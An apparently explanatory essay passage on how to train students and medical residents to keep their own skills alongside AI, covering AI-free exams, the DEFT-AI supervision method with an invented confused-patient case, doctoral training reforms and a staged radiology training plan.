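An exam without AI can reveal false proficiency, and preparing for it gives students a reason to practise recall. Glickenstein wants timed qualifying exams in mathematics to stay free of AI, with perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of the marks for finding flaws, repairing theorems and comparing definitions. He draws on a distinction by Corbin and others between rules that work only if students obey them and changes to the assessment itself. A supervised exam is the second kind, so it works even if nobody obeyed a rule against using chatbots at home.

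In an oral exam, the examiner can also ask follow-up questions. Glickenstein asks, for example, where exactly a proof uses a certain assumption and what the student would try next if the approach failed. A student who has only memorised an answer would struggle with these questions. But Koberda warns that personality, language, disability and nerves affect how people perform, so a school shouldn't rely on one oral exam alone.

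However, exams don't make students practise well. Many of the Turkish students asked the chatbot for answers even though they had an upcoming exam without AI. They may have needed to fail a few low-stakes tests before the exam to discover how little they were learning.

### DEFT-AI with one patient

Most teaching in hospitals happens in short conversations about patients. Abdulnour and colleagues designed DEFT-AI for these conversations. The letters stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation about using AI. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of slides for clinical teachers, describes what the supervisor asks at each step.

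In an invented case, a 78-year-old woman has been confused for two days, and a test finds bacteria in her urine. A resident describes her to a chatbot, which suggests a urinary tract infection and recommends antibiotics. He takes the chatbot's answer to his supervisor.

1. **Diagnosis.** The supervisor asks him to reason aloud, and to show her what he typed. He had wondered about a stroke or an infection. He had told the chatbot about the confusion and the bacteria but not about the patient's medicines.
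2. **Evidence.** She asks what supports an infection and what counts against it. The patient has no fever or pain, and many healthy older women have bacteria in their urine. He hasn't read the guideline that the chatbot cited. When he does, he finds that it advises looking for other causes first.
3. **Feedback.** She asks where his thinking and the chatbot's parted. He realises that he dropped the idea of a stroke as soon as he saw a confident answer, and that neither of them had considered the medicines.
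4. **Teaching.** The patient started a water tablet for blood pressure two weeks ago. The supervisor explains that these tablets can lower the level of sodium in the blood, which causes confusion. A blood test gives 118 millimoles per litre, and normal levels start at 135. She adds that a chatbot can't take account of a drug that nobody mentions.
5. **AI recommendation.** Next time, he should list the possible causes and the medicines himself, then ask the chatbot what he has missed. He shouldn't start treatment on its word.

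*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* says DEFT-AI requires trainees to state their own reasoning before they look at the AI's advice. That order would be better, but this resident had already read the advice, as many will have. Hindsight may have shaped his account of what he thought beforehand.

The method needs no new software and takes only a few minutes. Someone also makes the learner think about why the two answers differ, which may have been missing in the nutrition experiments. According to Medical Brief, Abdulnour and colleagues developed the method by drawing together more than 70 earlier publications, but no trial seems to have tested whether residents taught this way become better at diagnosing alone.

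In a JAMA article on medical training published on 14 October 2026, Jesse Burk-Rafel and Robert Wachter warn that early dependence on algorithms could cause never-skilling, according to Skai.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. They want doctors to train both with and without AI, and schools to teach critical thinking and how to check AI's diagnoses and treatment advice. AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care* (2026) reports that in November, Wachter and two other speakers urged the leaders of US medical schools to make changes quickly. Hardly anyone disputes that trainees need both kinds of practice, but how much of each they need and in what order is unsettled, and the trials so far provide little evidence on either question.

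### Reforming the doctorate

Doctoral students in mathematics can work slowly because they have no patients waiting. Koberda and Kontorovich (2026), in *The Dialectical Theorem*, suggest two exercises that students can do without anyone's permission. In the first, a student who has understood an argument with AI's help tries to rebuild it alone a few days later. In the second, students explain theorems to one another at a blackboard, without notes, while the others ask why each assumption is there. A physics student could do the same with a published calculation, working it through by hand and comparing the result.

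All of these exercises use recall, which improved retention in the experiment with the passage. Nobody seems to have tested these exercises on research students. Repeating known results has limits because, as Hogg pointed out, students must also learn to plan new work.

Kontorovich compares getting homework answers from a chatbot to lifting weights in a gym with a forklift. He thinks students can easily tell when they are doing this, but Koberda suspects that noticing it is a skill that comes with training. The evidence from other students favours Koberda's view, since the Turkish pupils with the plain chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less.

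In his essay, Koberda proposes two modes of training. Students would work without AI when the aim is to develop or test a particular ability, and use it freely, even aggressively, in much of their research. He would still expect a thesis to contain new mathematics, but it should also explain where the ideas came from, which approaches failed, how the result fits into the field, and which work the student gave to machines and how they checked it. The defence would count for more than it does now. Examiners might change an assumption and ask what no longer holds, or have the student rebuild part of a proof.

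Glickenstein's proposals are similar but more rule-based. A committee would approve each student's use of AI early on, treating help with grammar as low-risk and AI-written proofs as high-risk. Students could include only claims they could defend alone in the thesis. Glickenstein used AI to organise and draft his paper, and he includes the kind of disclosure he recommends.

A defence comes at the end, when a student who can't explain the thesis has already lost several years. The blackboard sessions may matter more, because they can reveal the problem in the first term. Both proposals also need a lot of professors' time. Karamanis complained that universities reward students and supervisors mainly for papers, and as long as they do, neither has much reason to spend an afternoon on a known theorem.

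### A three-stage plan for one trainee

Maya, a hypothetical first-year radiology resident, is learning to read chest X-rays. Her hospital has software that can write a full report. The hospital also has thousands of old X-rays with known diagnoses, so she can practice on them without her mistakes harming anyone.

| Stage | What Maya does | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Learn the basics | Studies X-rays with full explanations | Tested: worked solutions help beginners in other subjects |
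| 1 | Reads mixed X-rays alone, then sees the diagnosis | Tested: mixing and recall help in other subjects |
| 1 | Asks a chatbot to explain a sign, but not to read the X-ray | Conflicting results from tutor trials |
| 2. Compare with AI | Writes her own report before seeing the software's | Tested on nutrition choices: better decisions, no learning |
| 2 | Explains each difference to a supervisor, as in DEFT-AI | Conjecture |
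| 2 | Sees a weekly note on how she has used the software | Tested once, on fractions, with a promising result |
| 2 | Looks for planted errors, which become rarer | Conjecture |
| 3. Work with AI | Uses the software as her colleagues do, but reads one X-ray in five before seeing its report | Conjecture |
| 3 | Takes a test without AI every three months and explains five of her readings aloud | Tested in part: recall improves memory, but the interval is a guess |

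Maya moves through the stages separately for each kind of finding. By the spring she might be in the third stage for pneumonia, the second for collapsed lungs and still in the first for early tumours. This follows Tsim and colleagues' idea that competence is specific to each task, and it lets her work with AI before she is good at everything.

The hospital needs a pass mark, but a short test measures accuracy only roughly. If the pass mark is 32 correct out of 40 unseen X-rays, or 80 per cent, a resident whose true accuracy is only 70 per cent would still pass about one time in nine. A second test a few weeks later would catch most such cases and show whether the resident had remembered what she learned. If her score falls in the third stage, she goes back to the second stage for that finding.

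The order of the first two stages is one of the least certain parts of the plan. To test it, a hospital could randomly assign half of its new residents to start by comparing their reports with the software's, then give all the new residents the same unaided test after a year. With 20 residents in each group, the trial would reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting a difference as small as the gain in Sierra Leone would take about 230 residents in each group, so many hospitals would have to take part.
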